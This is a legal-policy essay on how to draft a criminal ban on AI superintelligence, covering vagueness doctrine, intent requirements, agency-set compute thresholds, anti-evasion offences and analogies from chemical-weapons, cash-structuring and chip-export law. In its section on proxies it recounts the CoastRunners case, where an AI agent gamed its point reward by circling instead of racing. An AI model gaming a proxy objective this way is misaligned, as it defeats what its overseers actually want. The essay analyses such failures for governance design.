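A vague law can be unfair even if it is cheap. American courts strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can decide whom to punish. But they tolerate a good deal of uncertainty short of that. In 1913 the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Justice Holmes wrote that a man's fate often depends on his "estimating rightly, that is, as the jury subsequently estimates it, some matter of degree".

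*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) explains when judges are more forgiving of vague wording. A village in Illinois required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a record shop that also sold pipes and rolling papers, argued that it couldn't tell which goods this covered. The Court thought the words "marketed for use" were clear enough for a shop that had displayed some of its goods near *High Times* magazine and a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*.

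The Court allows more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can read the law beforehand and ask officials what it means. It allows less when the penalty is criminal, and even less when the law might restrict free speech. A requirement of intent can make up for some vagueness.

A ban on superintelligence would do well on the first of these points, because AI laboratories employ many lawyers, but badly on the second. Free speech protections could also be a problem. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that American courts have held that computer code can be a form of expression, so a ban on publishing a model's code would probably face stricter review than a ban on running it on a training cluster.

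*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a warning for anyone drafting a law about risk. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after a felony conviction. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 15 years if he had three previous convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government counted his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as one of the three.

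Under the statute, judges had to ignore what Johnson had done with the shotgun, imagine the ordinary version of the crime, and decide whether that version was risky enough. The Supreme Court had already tried four times to make sense of the clause, and lower courts still disagreed about it, so this time the Court struck it down.

The Court added that it generally saw no problem with laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. A ban on training a model that creates a substantial risk of mass death might therefore survive if the jury had to consider the actual model. But a ban on models "of a kind that ordinarily leads to superintelligence" would have the same fault as the clause in *Johnson*, and would be even harder to apply because there are no known cases from which to judge what is ordinary.

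Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting someone of an act that was not a crime when they committed it. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as requiring criminal law to be clear enough that people can foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what could make them guilty.

The European Court of Human Rights expects more foresight from professionals. In 1996 it ruled against Michel Cantoni, a French supermarket manager convicted in France of selling vitamin C, antiseptics and other products that only pharmacists could sell. French courts disagreed about which of these were medicines, but the European court thought a manager who took proper advice would have known he risked prosecution.

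The European Court of Human Rights tolerates some vagueness in criminal law, but within limits. In 2009 it ruled for Jaak Liivik, the former head of Estonia's privatisation agency. Estonian courts had convicted him of causing significant damage through the sale of the state railway, counting as damage both a risk to state property and harm to the state's reputation. The European judges found these criteria too vague for him to have foreseen a conviction. A British ban that punished developers for creating an undefined "risk to humanity" could invite a similar complaint. British judges could declare that the ban breached the European Convention on Human Rights, but they could not strike down an Act of Parliament.

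### What a requirement of intent adds

Drafters sometimes add "with intent to" to a vague offence in the hope of fixing the vagueness. The phrase does protect people who break the law by mistake. For example, if a weather laboratory produced something that experts later called superintelligence, its staff could not have intended that, even if the statute defined the word badly.

An intent requirement does not settle which models count as "artificial superintelligence". A company might say openly that it wants a model that can outperform every human at software and mathematics, though not at running a business or making friends. The prosecutor can easily prove what the company intended, but neither side can be sure whether such a model would meet the definition.

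Parliament or Congress could go further and require proof that the company knew its project was illegal. That would protect companies that honestly misunderstood the law, but also those that found a lawyer willing to tell them the project was legal.

In *Screws v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court divided over whether requiring intent can cure a vague statute. Claude Screws, a Georgia sheriff, had arrested a Black man named Robert Hall and, with two other officers, beaten him to death. Prosecutors charged the three with "willfully" depriving Hall of his constitutional rights. The justices in the majority held that the statute was not too vague if it required intent to violate a right that the Constitution or court decisions had already made definite. Three dissenters replied that requiring intent does not define conduct that the statute leaves undefined.

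The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An intent requirement could help in *Screws* because courts had already defined some of the rights in earlier cases. If Congress banned superintelligence now, there would be no such cases, so the dissenters' objection would be much stronger.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows what can happen when a law lacks a settled definition. Besides break-ins, it covers people who intentionally go beyond the access they have. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that a literal reading would make criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans who share a password or look at social media at work. The intent requirement would not exclude them, because they do these things intentionally. Prosecutors did charge people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules, until the courts narrowed the law.

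One of these defendants was Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who helped create a false MySpace profile of a teenage boy. Messages from the profile hurt a 13-year-old neighbour, who then killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of minor offences for breaching MySpace's terms, but in 2009 the judge threw out the convictions. He thought treating any deliberate breach of a website's terms as a crime would make the law too vague, and that the word "intentionally" set no real limit.

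An intent requirement is more useful where a law covers both harmful conduct and very similar conduct that society wants. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of several plasterboard makers that had telephoned each other to check prices. The companies said they were trying to comply with another law on price discrimination. The Court held that a criminal antitrust case requires proof of intent, partly because illegal conduct can be hard to distinguish from ordinary business, and businesspeople afraid of prison might avoid both. It accepted knowledge of the probable effects as sufficient intent.

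An AI ban could give the same protection to researchers working near the line. The legislature would still have to define that line or appoint someone else to define it.

### Legislature, agency, court or jury

| Who settles the meaning | When a developer learns it | How it changes | Main difficulty for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Before training | A new Act | It may take years to act |
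| Agency | Before training, if it publishes a definition in time | A new regulation | It needs clear authority and expert staff |
| Court | Usually after a prosecution or lawsuit has begun | A later judgment | There may be few cases, followed by long appeals |
| Jury | At the verdict | The next jury may disagree | It usually gives no reasons and sets no precedent |

American juries have a larger role than this ordering suggests. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the jury must decide every element of a crime, including whether a false statement was material. A judge could explain what "superintelligence" means, but the jury would decide whether the defendant's project fit the explanation. Different juries could reach different verdicts on similar projects without having to give reasons.

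American agencies, which seem the natural bodies to write technical definitions, have lost some of their influence over what statutes mean. For 40 years federal judges followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishermen challenged a regulation that made them pay for the official observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view.

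Suppose Congress prohibited "superintelligence" without defining it, and the Commerce Department announced that the term meant any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Under *Chevron*, a judge would have asked whether that reading was reasonable. Now the judge would look for the best reading, and another judge might find a different one. The change matters mainly for licences, civil fines and other regulation, because the Supreme Court had already said in 2014 that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws.

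Congress can avoid much of this problem by explicitly authorising the agency to define a term or fill in details, which *Loper Bright* permits. Judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A statute that defined a prohibited system as "one that meets the criteria set by the Secretary" would therefore give officials much more power than one that left "superintelligence" undefined and relied on judges to consult them.

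Such a power can even support prison sentences. In the early 1980s chemists were inventing new drugs faster than the government could ban them, since adding a drug to the permanent list took six to twelve months. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted of making a stimulant called "Euphoria", objected that only Congress could create crimes. In 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument because Congress had placed meaningful limits on the Attorney General's power.

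AI regulators could use a similar procedure for a newly discovered training method, but it would be harder to define than a drug. The drug officials could analyse a pill and name the molecule, while a training method has no exact formula and a small change might take it outside the description.

The EU has given its executive a narrower power. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, for example because algorithms or chips have become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, and either can revoke the power. This is quicker than amending the Act, but a training run could still start and finish while the two institutions were considering the change.

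California's legislature has kept the power to change the definitions in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can only recommend changes, whereas SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency change the definition itself.

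Choosing whether the legislature or an agency should set the threshold is harder when violators can go to prison. Voters can remove legislators who set a foolish threshold but not an agency's technical staff, and many people will dislike the idea of an official creating a crime by changing a number. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting how high or low the agency may set the threshold. It would also have to protect developers who had already started a training run. If the threshold fell from 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the fourth month of a six-month run, a fair law would give the developer time to stop before making the rest of the run a crime.

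### When a proxy stops tracking its target

This power to update definitions is necessary because proxies go wrong. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, calls this governance misspecification. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines it as a legal rule's unsuccessful reliance on a proxy term or measurement.

The name comes from AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to count. The agent learned to score more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while hitting other boats and sometimes catching fire.

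What legislators want, what they write down, and what happens once people and officials act on it can all differ. For example, a developer might split a training run to stay below a compute threshold, which complies with the written rule without serving the legislators' purpose.

The U.S. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become a standard household appliance, but hardly anyone bought them. The Act required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties, but its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the appeals court found that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied its music from a hard drive. The judges admitted that this would "effectively eviscerate" the Act.

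When Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, it had in mind "black boxes", physical devices for decoding films and television without paying. But it banned any "technology, product, service, device" designed mainly for that purpose. The boxes never appeared, and pirates shared free software instead. Courts applied the ban to the software and even to web links to it, which raised free-speech questions that Congress had not expected.

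The article treats both statutes as failures, but the 1998 law seems to have turned out better than the 1992 law. Congress wanted to stop people breaking copy protection, and the 1998 law's broad wording covered a method Congress had not foreseen. That wording also created uncertainty about speech, which the courts eventually resolved in the law's favour. Legislators writing a ban to prevent a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the error in the 1998 law to the one in the 1992 law.

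Export controls on supercomputers show how little frequent updating can achieve. The US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, so it restricted exports of machines above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the limit from 195 in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. They raised it three more times in 2000, to a final 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 limit.

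By then engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Whatever the limit was, anyone who could buy enough permitted machines could build one that exceeded it. The government had been willing to change the limit, but it kept using the same measure until 2006, even though the speed of a single machine no longer indicated how much computing power a buyer could assemble. A regulator of AI would need authority both to move the threshold and to replace training compute with another measure.

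More recent chip controls had a similar start. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of them to fall outside the limits and sold those versions there. The department closed this gap a year later, in October 2023, and waived the usual 30-day wait before a regulation takes effect. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to avoid the limits again, she would control it "the very next day".

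*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests that legislators avoid proxies where possible, state the law's purpose in its text and require courts to interpret the rest in light of that purpose. It also suggests that they require regular reviews and let agencies act quickly, though existing review duties often become a box-ticking exercise, according to the article.

Its example of a law without a proxy is the Sherman Act, which makes contracts in restraint of trade illegal. But nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act banned only unreasonable restraints. Judges spent much of the next century working out which restraints were unreasonable. Courts now treat a few practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal in themselves. Criminal prosecutions usually involve these practices, so even under this open-ended law, people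 mostly go to prison for conduct that judges have banned by something close to a rule.

A purpose clause could help a judge interpret the wording of a compute threshold, such as whether the operations in a crashed training run count towards the total, but it couldn't bring a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations above a threshold of 10²⁶. In a criminal case, the principle of fair notice would also discourage a judge from stretching the text to cover a defendant merely because doing so seemed necessary to achieve the law's purpose.

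Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, are sceptical of relying on replacing each worn-out test with a better one. They accept that this has benefits but argue that regulators end up chasing problems that their own measurements helped create. This seems right, though a regulator that did not replace a broken test would be worse off.

### Regulating conduct instead of things

Lawmakers can also avoid bad definitions by relying on fewer of them. Casey and Lemley observe that nobody, including the experts, has produced a decent definition of a robot or of AI, and that legislators who try to regulate one thing repeatedly end up regulating others.

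 Their article, *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), recommends regulating behaviour wherever possible, so that it doesn't matter what kind of thing is behaving.

In rough terms, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, the American law against ticket-buying bots, forbids people to get around the security measures that enforce a website's limit on purchases. It doesn't need to define a bot, and someone who evades the limit by hand also breaks the law.

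When a law must distinguish robots from everything else, Casey and Lemley would let courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. They think courts are generally better placed than legislators to make "I know it when I see it" judgments. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write a temporary one.

The advice works well for harms that people already recognise. A law against breaking into computers can apply to whoever runs the software, whether it is a simple script or GPT-6 Astra. But a ban on superintelligence prohibits training or building something, so it means little unless it specifies what that thing is.

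Drafters could regulate conduct more directly by forbidding particular steps, such as letting an AI system redesign and retrain itself without human approval. They would then have to define "redesign" and "approval", which may be easier than defining superintelligence because investigators can look for both in a laboratory's records. But a company might reach the same result by a method the drafters had not foreseen.

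Case-by-case decisions also suit delivery robots better than superintelligence, since a court that misjudges a delivery robot can correct itself next year.

### From principles to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that the law start mostly with principles and say it should probably move towards more precise rules as people learn more. A principle might be that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities with a named procedure. They also recommend having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply the principles, and urgently building up regulators' expertise.

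Their case rests on seven explicit assumptions. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions, and that AI companies can cope with some legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

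The assumptions about knowledge still look sound. A regulator who had written a detailed testing procedure in 2024 would have had to replace much of it by now, since OpenAI has retired some of its own tests that its models had come to score too well on. Whether the assumption about uncertainty holds depends on the penalty. A large company can cope with not knowing exactly what "safe and secure" means if a mistake leads to a meeting with officials, or even a fine. That uncertainty is harder to accept for an engineer who could go to prison, and the rulings on fair notice exist largely to protect such people.

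The proposal also depends on close supervision, which is much harder to provide than a principle. In early July 2026 OpenAI could have said it was following a principle of testing dangerous models securely, because it had repaired the faults it knew about before restarting its tests. An official could have objected before the Hugging Face break-in only if they had seen the incident records, understood them and had the power to delay the restart. Without such officials, the company judges its own compliance with the principle until something goes wrong.

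This is why the proposal gives little support to leaving definitions to judges. Schuett and colleagues want a specialist regulator to discuss the principle with companies while they work. The regulator could order a company to stop a training run before it finished. A judge would be applying an equally open-ended phrase, but would normally have only one case, brought after the event, and no staff of engineers.

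Their timetable is harder to accept for a ban. They would write the precise rules after people understand the technology better, but supporters of a ban fear that an irreversible mistake could come first. If that fear is justified, it may be safer to start with a crude, cautious rule than to wait for a good one. The legislature could relax the rule as evidence came in, but it might never do so, because the companies and patients who might have benefited from a forbidden model can't easily show what they lost.

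The two approaches can coexist, since Schuett and colleagues allow some requirements to be rules from the beginning and think the right amount of detail varies between requirements. California's SB 53 already combines them by using numerical thresholds to determine which developers must publish a safety framework, while leaving much of the framework's content to those developers. That is a cautious way to begin regulating an industry. A criminal ban would instead have to be precise about what it prohibits, because the defendant needs to know above all what not to build.

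## Laws that combine a threshold with a test of purpose

A single law can use both a threshold and a test of purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use, but uses lists of chemicals and weight thresholds to decide which factories inspectors should visit. U.S. laws on cash deposits and computer chips combine the two tests in other ways.

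### Banned by purpose, inspected by list

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

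Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A plastics factory may hold tonnes of it, but the same phosgene becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to put it in a shell. The condition about types and quantities means that investigators don't have to rely entirely on what the owner claims. A laboratory testing antidotes might need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but that purpose would not justify holding 500 kilograms.

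The treaty also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, but they do not define what it bans. They determine what governments must declare and where inspectors can go:

| List | Example | Peaceful use | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | 100 grams, for a research or medical laboratory | The same |
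| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, from which chemists can make mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| None | Chlorine | Water treatment | None | None |

The ban couldn't depend on the lists, because chlorine can kill but listing it would burden a huge number of ordinary businesses. Whether chlorine is a chemical weapon depends on what people do with it. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma five years earlier, killing 43 people.

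### What the lists missed in Salisbury

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a group that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived. That June a man named Charlie Rowley and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists, became ill within 15 minutes and later died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

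No Novichok was on the schedules at the time. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but kept quiet during the treaty negotiations because they didn't want to expose their sources or draw attention to a new poison. The purpose test still made Novichoks illegal as weapons from 1997, when the treaty took effect. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, any member could have stockpiled them legally.

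The first changes ever made to the schedules took about 20 months from proposal to taking effect. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal a month later. Russia then formally objected to the first proposal, and the members approved both in November 2019 only after Russia had dropped part of its own. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, as OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) records.

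The Novichoks were already illegal before they were listed, but governments now have to declare most facilities that make them, and inspectors visit those facilities. These duties don't apply to facilities that a country has already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents originated.

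The new entries were also incomplete. One covers a single compound but none of its close relatives, which Costanzi and Koblentz call a dangerous loophole. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled two of the new entries but was not on the list.

Kelle (2022) concluded in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that lists can never fully implement a general ban, and urged the treaty's members to reaffirm the purpose test at their 2023 review conference. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

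A purpose test can also cover too much once it becomes criminal law. Congress copied the treaty's definition into an American statute in 1998. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, later spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb slightly. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

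The Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction in 2014 because it did not think Congress had clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. Three justices thought the words of the statute plainly covered her, and their reading had some support, since her purpose was certainly not peaceful. An AI statute that banned every "harmful purpose" would have the same problem, because it would cover a teenager who used a chatbot to write abusive messages.

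### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a purpose test but no schedules and no inspectorate. According to the U.S. government's *CWC Article by Article*, the biological treaty bans germs and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies the kind and the amount. This test is slightly more objective than the chemical treaty's because it depends on whether the stock is justified rather than on what its owner intends, so a government couldn't justify a tonne of anthrax by promising never to use it.

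The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the laboratory. Other countries could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

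Inspectors might not have found the programme. The chemical treaty's inspectors didn't uncover the Novichok work, because they mainly visit sites that governments declare. But they did confirm the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the biological treaty has no similar way to verify destruction.

The comparison suggests that a law against training an AI model for a forbidden purpose needs a separate reporting duty that doesn't depend on purpose. A developer with a forbidden aim will not disclose it voluntarily, but the computing operations used in training can be counted.

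### Splitting cash

An American bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report is not an accusation, but investigators can use it to look for drug dealers and tax evaders. Those people therefore have a reason to split their cash into smaller sums.

In 1986, Congress made it a crime to "structure" a transaction for the purpose of evading a report (Section 5324 of Title 31, U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The regulatory definition of structuring, as reproduced by the compliance website QuickCEN, covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days, even if no single sum exceeds $10,000.

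Suppose a car dealer has $24,000 in cash:

| What she does | Does the bank file a cash report? | Is she guilty of structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits it all at once | Yes | No |
| Makes three deposits of $8,000 at one bank on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows they are all hers | Yes, if she split them to avoid a report |
| Deposits $8,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No | Yes, if she split them to avoid a report |
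| Banks each day's takings, which happen to be $8,000 | No | No |

The second row depends on an aggregation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which treats one customer's transactions on the same business day as a single transaction if the bank knows about them. The rule only adds up amounts, so it needs no proof of intent. But it does not apply across several days, and extending it to a month would produce reports on nearly every shop. The structuring offence covers the deliberate cases that the rule misses.

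In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide how much a defendant must know. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. A casino employee then took him to several local banks. Because the banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each one.

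Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and meant to avoid it. But the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the Court held by five votes to four that the prosecutor also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Justice Ginsburg gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks reports might lead to a tax audit. She might not know that this was a crime. The Court also noted that people often split payments legally to avoid a tax, as when someone makes one gift on 31 December and another the next day.

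Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that the statute already required a wrongful purpose, that of evading the report. Anyone with that purpose knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, so they can hardly claim unfair surprise.

After the ruling, the government had to drop many pending cases and people already convicted petitioned the courts, according to *Structuring*, from the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors. In September 1994, eight months after the ruling, Congress sided with the dissenters and removed the word "willfully" from the offence. A prosecutor now has to prove that the defendant acted to evade a report, but not that the defendant knew this was a crime.

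A case similar to Ginsburg's shopkeeper example later occurred. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a Mexican restaurant in Iowa and usually deposited less than $10,000 at a time. It never charged her with a crime, and it returned the money after newspapers reported the story. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was deposited to hide another crime.

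Section 5324 refers to the reporting duties and doesn't mention $10,000, so it still applies when officials change the threshold. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), some cheque-cashing and money-transfer businesses near the Mexican border must currently report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Section 5324 needs no amendment to cover people who split money to stay below $1,000 there. The general threshold has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that was worth about $80,000 in today's money. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that the Treasury is considering raising the general threshold.

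### Chips built to fit the rules

The American chip controls of October 2022 had no comparable way to cover Nvidia's redesigned chips. They restricted exports to China of chips that met or exceeded two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

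Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a processing score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. For the Chinese market, Nvidia produced the A800, which had the same processing score but slower links. It later modified the newer H100 in much the same way to make the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules |
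|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2023 rules removed the threshold for link speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under the rules. They also covered some chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. Otherwise, buyers could have replaced one large chip with several small ones.

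Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400. The chip was much weaker than the H100 at training models, but its fast memory, which the score did not measure, made it good at running them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, this time naming the chip without waiting to find a better formula.

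The export regulations forbid acting "with intent to evade" them, but the government treated the A800 as legal and changed the rule. That seems right, because Nvidia said publicly that it had designed the chip to meet the published limit, and a company that builds a weaker product to stay within a legal limit is normally complying with the law. The problem was that the A800 wasn't much weaker in the ways that mattered.

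The same regulations also restrict exports based on what the exporter knows. A graphics card well below every performance limit can need a licence if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to help design missiles or build a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The Commerce Department publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer whose business has no use for the product or a delivery address that belongs to a freight company.

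These end-use controls cover cases that the performance limits miss. If a bakery orders 3,000 graphics cards, the seller can't defend the sale by pointing out that each card falls below those limits. In May 2025 the department warned that the controls can also apply to chips for training AI models, if the supplier knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But the controls do little against buyers who lie convincingly. A smuggler can set up a plausible data-centre company in a third country and buy from an honest seller, who breaks no rule.

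A purpose test may need a numerical threshold to define the forbidden purpose. The seller's knowledge triggers the supercomputer control, for example, but the regulations define a supercomputer by its computing speed and physical volume.

### Three combinations for an AI law

Drafters could combine a compute threshold with a test of purpose in three main ways. The wordings and figures below are invented:

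- **A threshold for reporting and purpose for prohibition.** Anyone planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations must report it. No one may train a model of any size for the purpose of creating superintelligence.
- **A threshold with an anti-evasion offence.** No one may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. No one may divide training for the purpose of staying below that figure.
- **A threshold as a presumption.** The law presumes that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is trying to create superintelligence, unless they prove another purpose.

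Under the first clause, which follows the chemical treaty, Developer B would have to report its weather model but could keep training it. Developer A's aims would break the law, but it uses too little computing power to have to file a report, so inspectors would probably learn about it only through its advertising. Developer C would not be guilty, because it wanted to build a useful assistant, but its report might lead an inspector to test the model.

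The presumption has a precedent in drug law. In Singapore, a court presumes that anyone with more than two grams of pure heroin is trafficking, and the defendant must prove otherwise. Canada once had a harsher version that set no minimum quantity. David Oakes, whom police caught with eight small vials of hashish oil, would have had to prove that he was not a dealer. The Supreme Court of Canada struck the provision down in 1986, partly because possessing a small amount does not suggest dealing.

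Under such a presumption, B could escape conviction by showing the court its weather data, but it would first have to risk prosecution. The EU's compute presumption is gentler, because a provider rebuts it before a regulator, with arguments about the model's characteristics rather than the provider's aims. The Canadian objection would matter in a criminal court. Two grams of heroin is more than most users carry, so the quantity is some evidence of dealing. A very large training run is much weaker evidence of an attempt at superintelligence, since a company might equally want a better product. C could truthfully say that it wanted a better product, so the presumption would fail to cover one of the developers that legislators worry about most.

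### Developer D and the anti-evasion offence

Developer D's four successive runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations total 3 × 10²⁶, so an aggregation rule like California's puts D over the threshold without any proof of intent. D might avoid that rule by doing only the first run itself and giving each of the other three to a different company. The anti-evasion offence covers this arrangement too, if D made it in order to stay below the threshold.

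The prosecutor would have to prove far less than under a ban on trying to build superintelligence. D's purpose concerns only the compute threshold, so nobody has to define superintelligence or guess what the finished model might do. The evidence could be an email telling engineers to stop at 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or contracts under which each company continues training D's model and the last one returns it to D. D could offer an innocent explanation, such as having run out of chips and needing partners. A jury can judge that explanation fairly well, much as it can judge why someone visited several banks in one afternoon.

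The drafters should choose the mental element carefully, since Congress had to correct its own choice after *Ratzlaf*. If the statute said "willfully", a developer that had split a training run to stay below the threshold might claim that its lawyers had told it splitting was allowed. Requiring only a purpose of staying below the threshold would remove that defence. This rule would be less harsh on developers than it was on restaurant owners, because a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can be expected to know the law. A junior engineer who configured the runs as instructed might deserve more protection.

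The offence must not cover a developer that simply trains a smaller model. If E gives up a plan for 3 × 10²⁶ operations and trains one model with 9 × 10²⁵, it acts, like D, for the purpose of staying below the threshold, but legislators intended the threshold to have that effect. The words "divide training" are meant to distinguish D from E. They do so when each run continues from the last, because the result is plainly one model.

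These laws work less well if a developer trains four specialist models and has them cooperate. Three deposits of $8,000 always add up to $24,000, but four models trained with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations each might together be nearly as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶, or much less capable. A court would need a test for when separate models count as one system, and the developer's lawyers would design the product around that test.

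The offence also does not address more efficient methods. If D discovers how to get the same abilities from 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it complies with the law, as Nvidia did with the A800. Only a new threshold or another measure could address this.

### A general model has no single purpose

The chemical treaty's technique is harder to apply to AI than the rules on cash. Inspectors can check what a plastics factory does with phosgene by following the pipes, and the factory uses the chemical up. A general AI model can help a hospital and a fraudster at the same time, and helping one does not make it less available to the other. Its developer can truthfully name many peaceful purposes, and a court that looked at users' purposes instead would find both good and bad ones.

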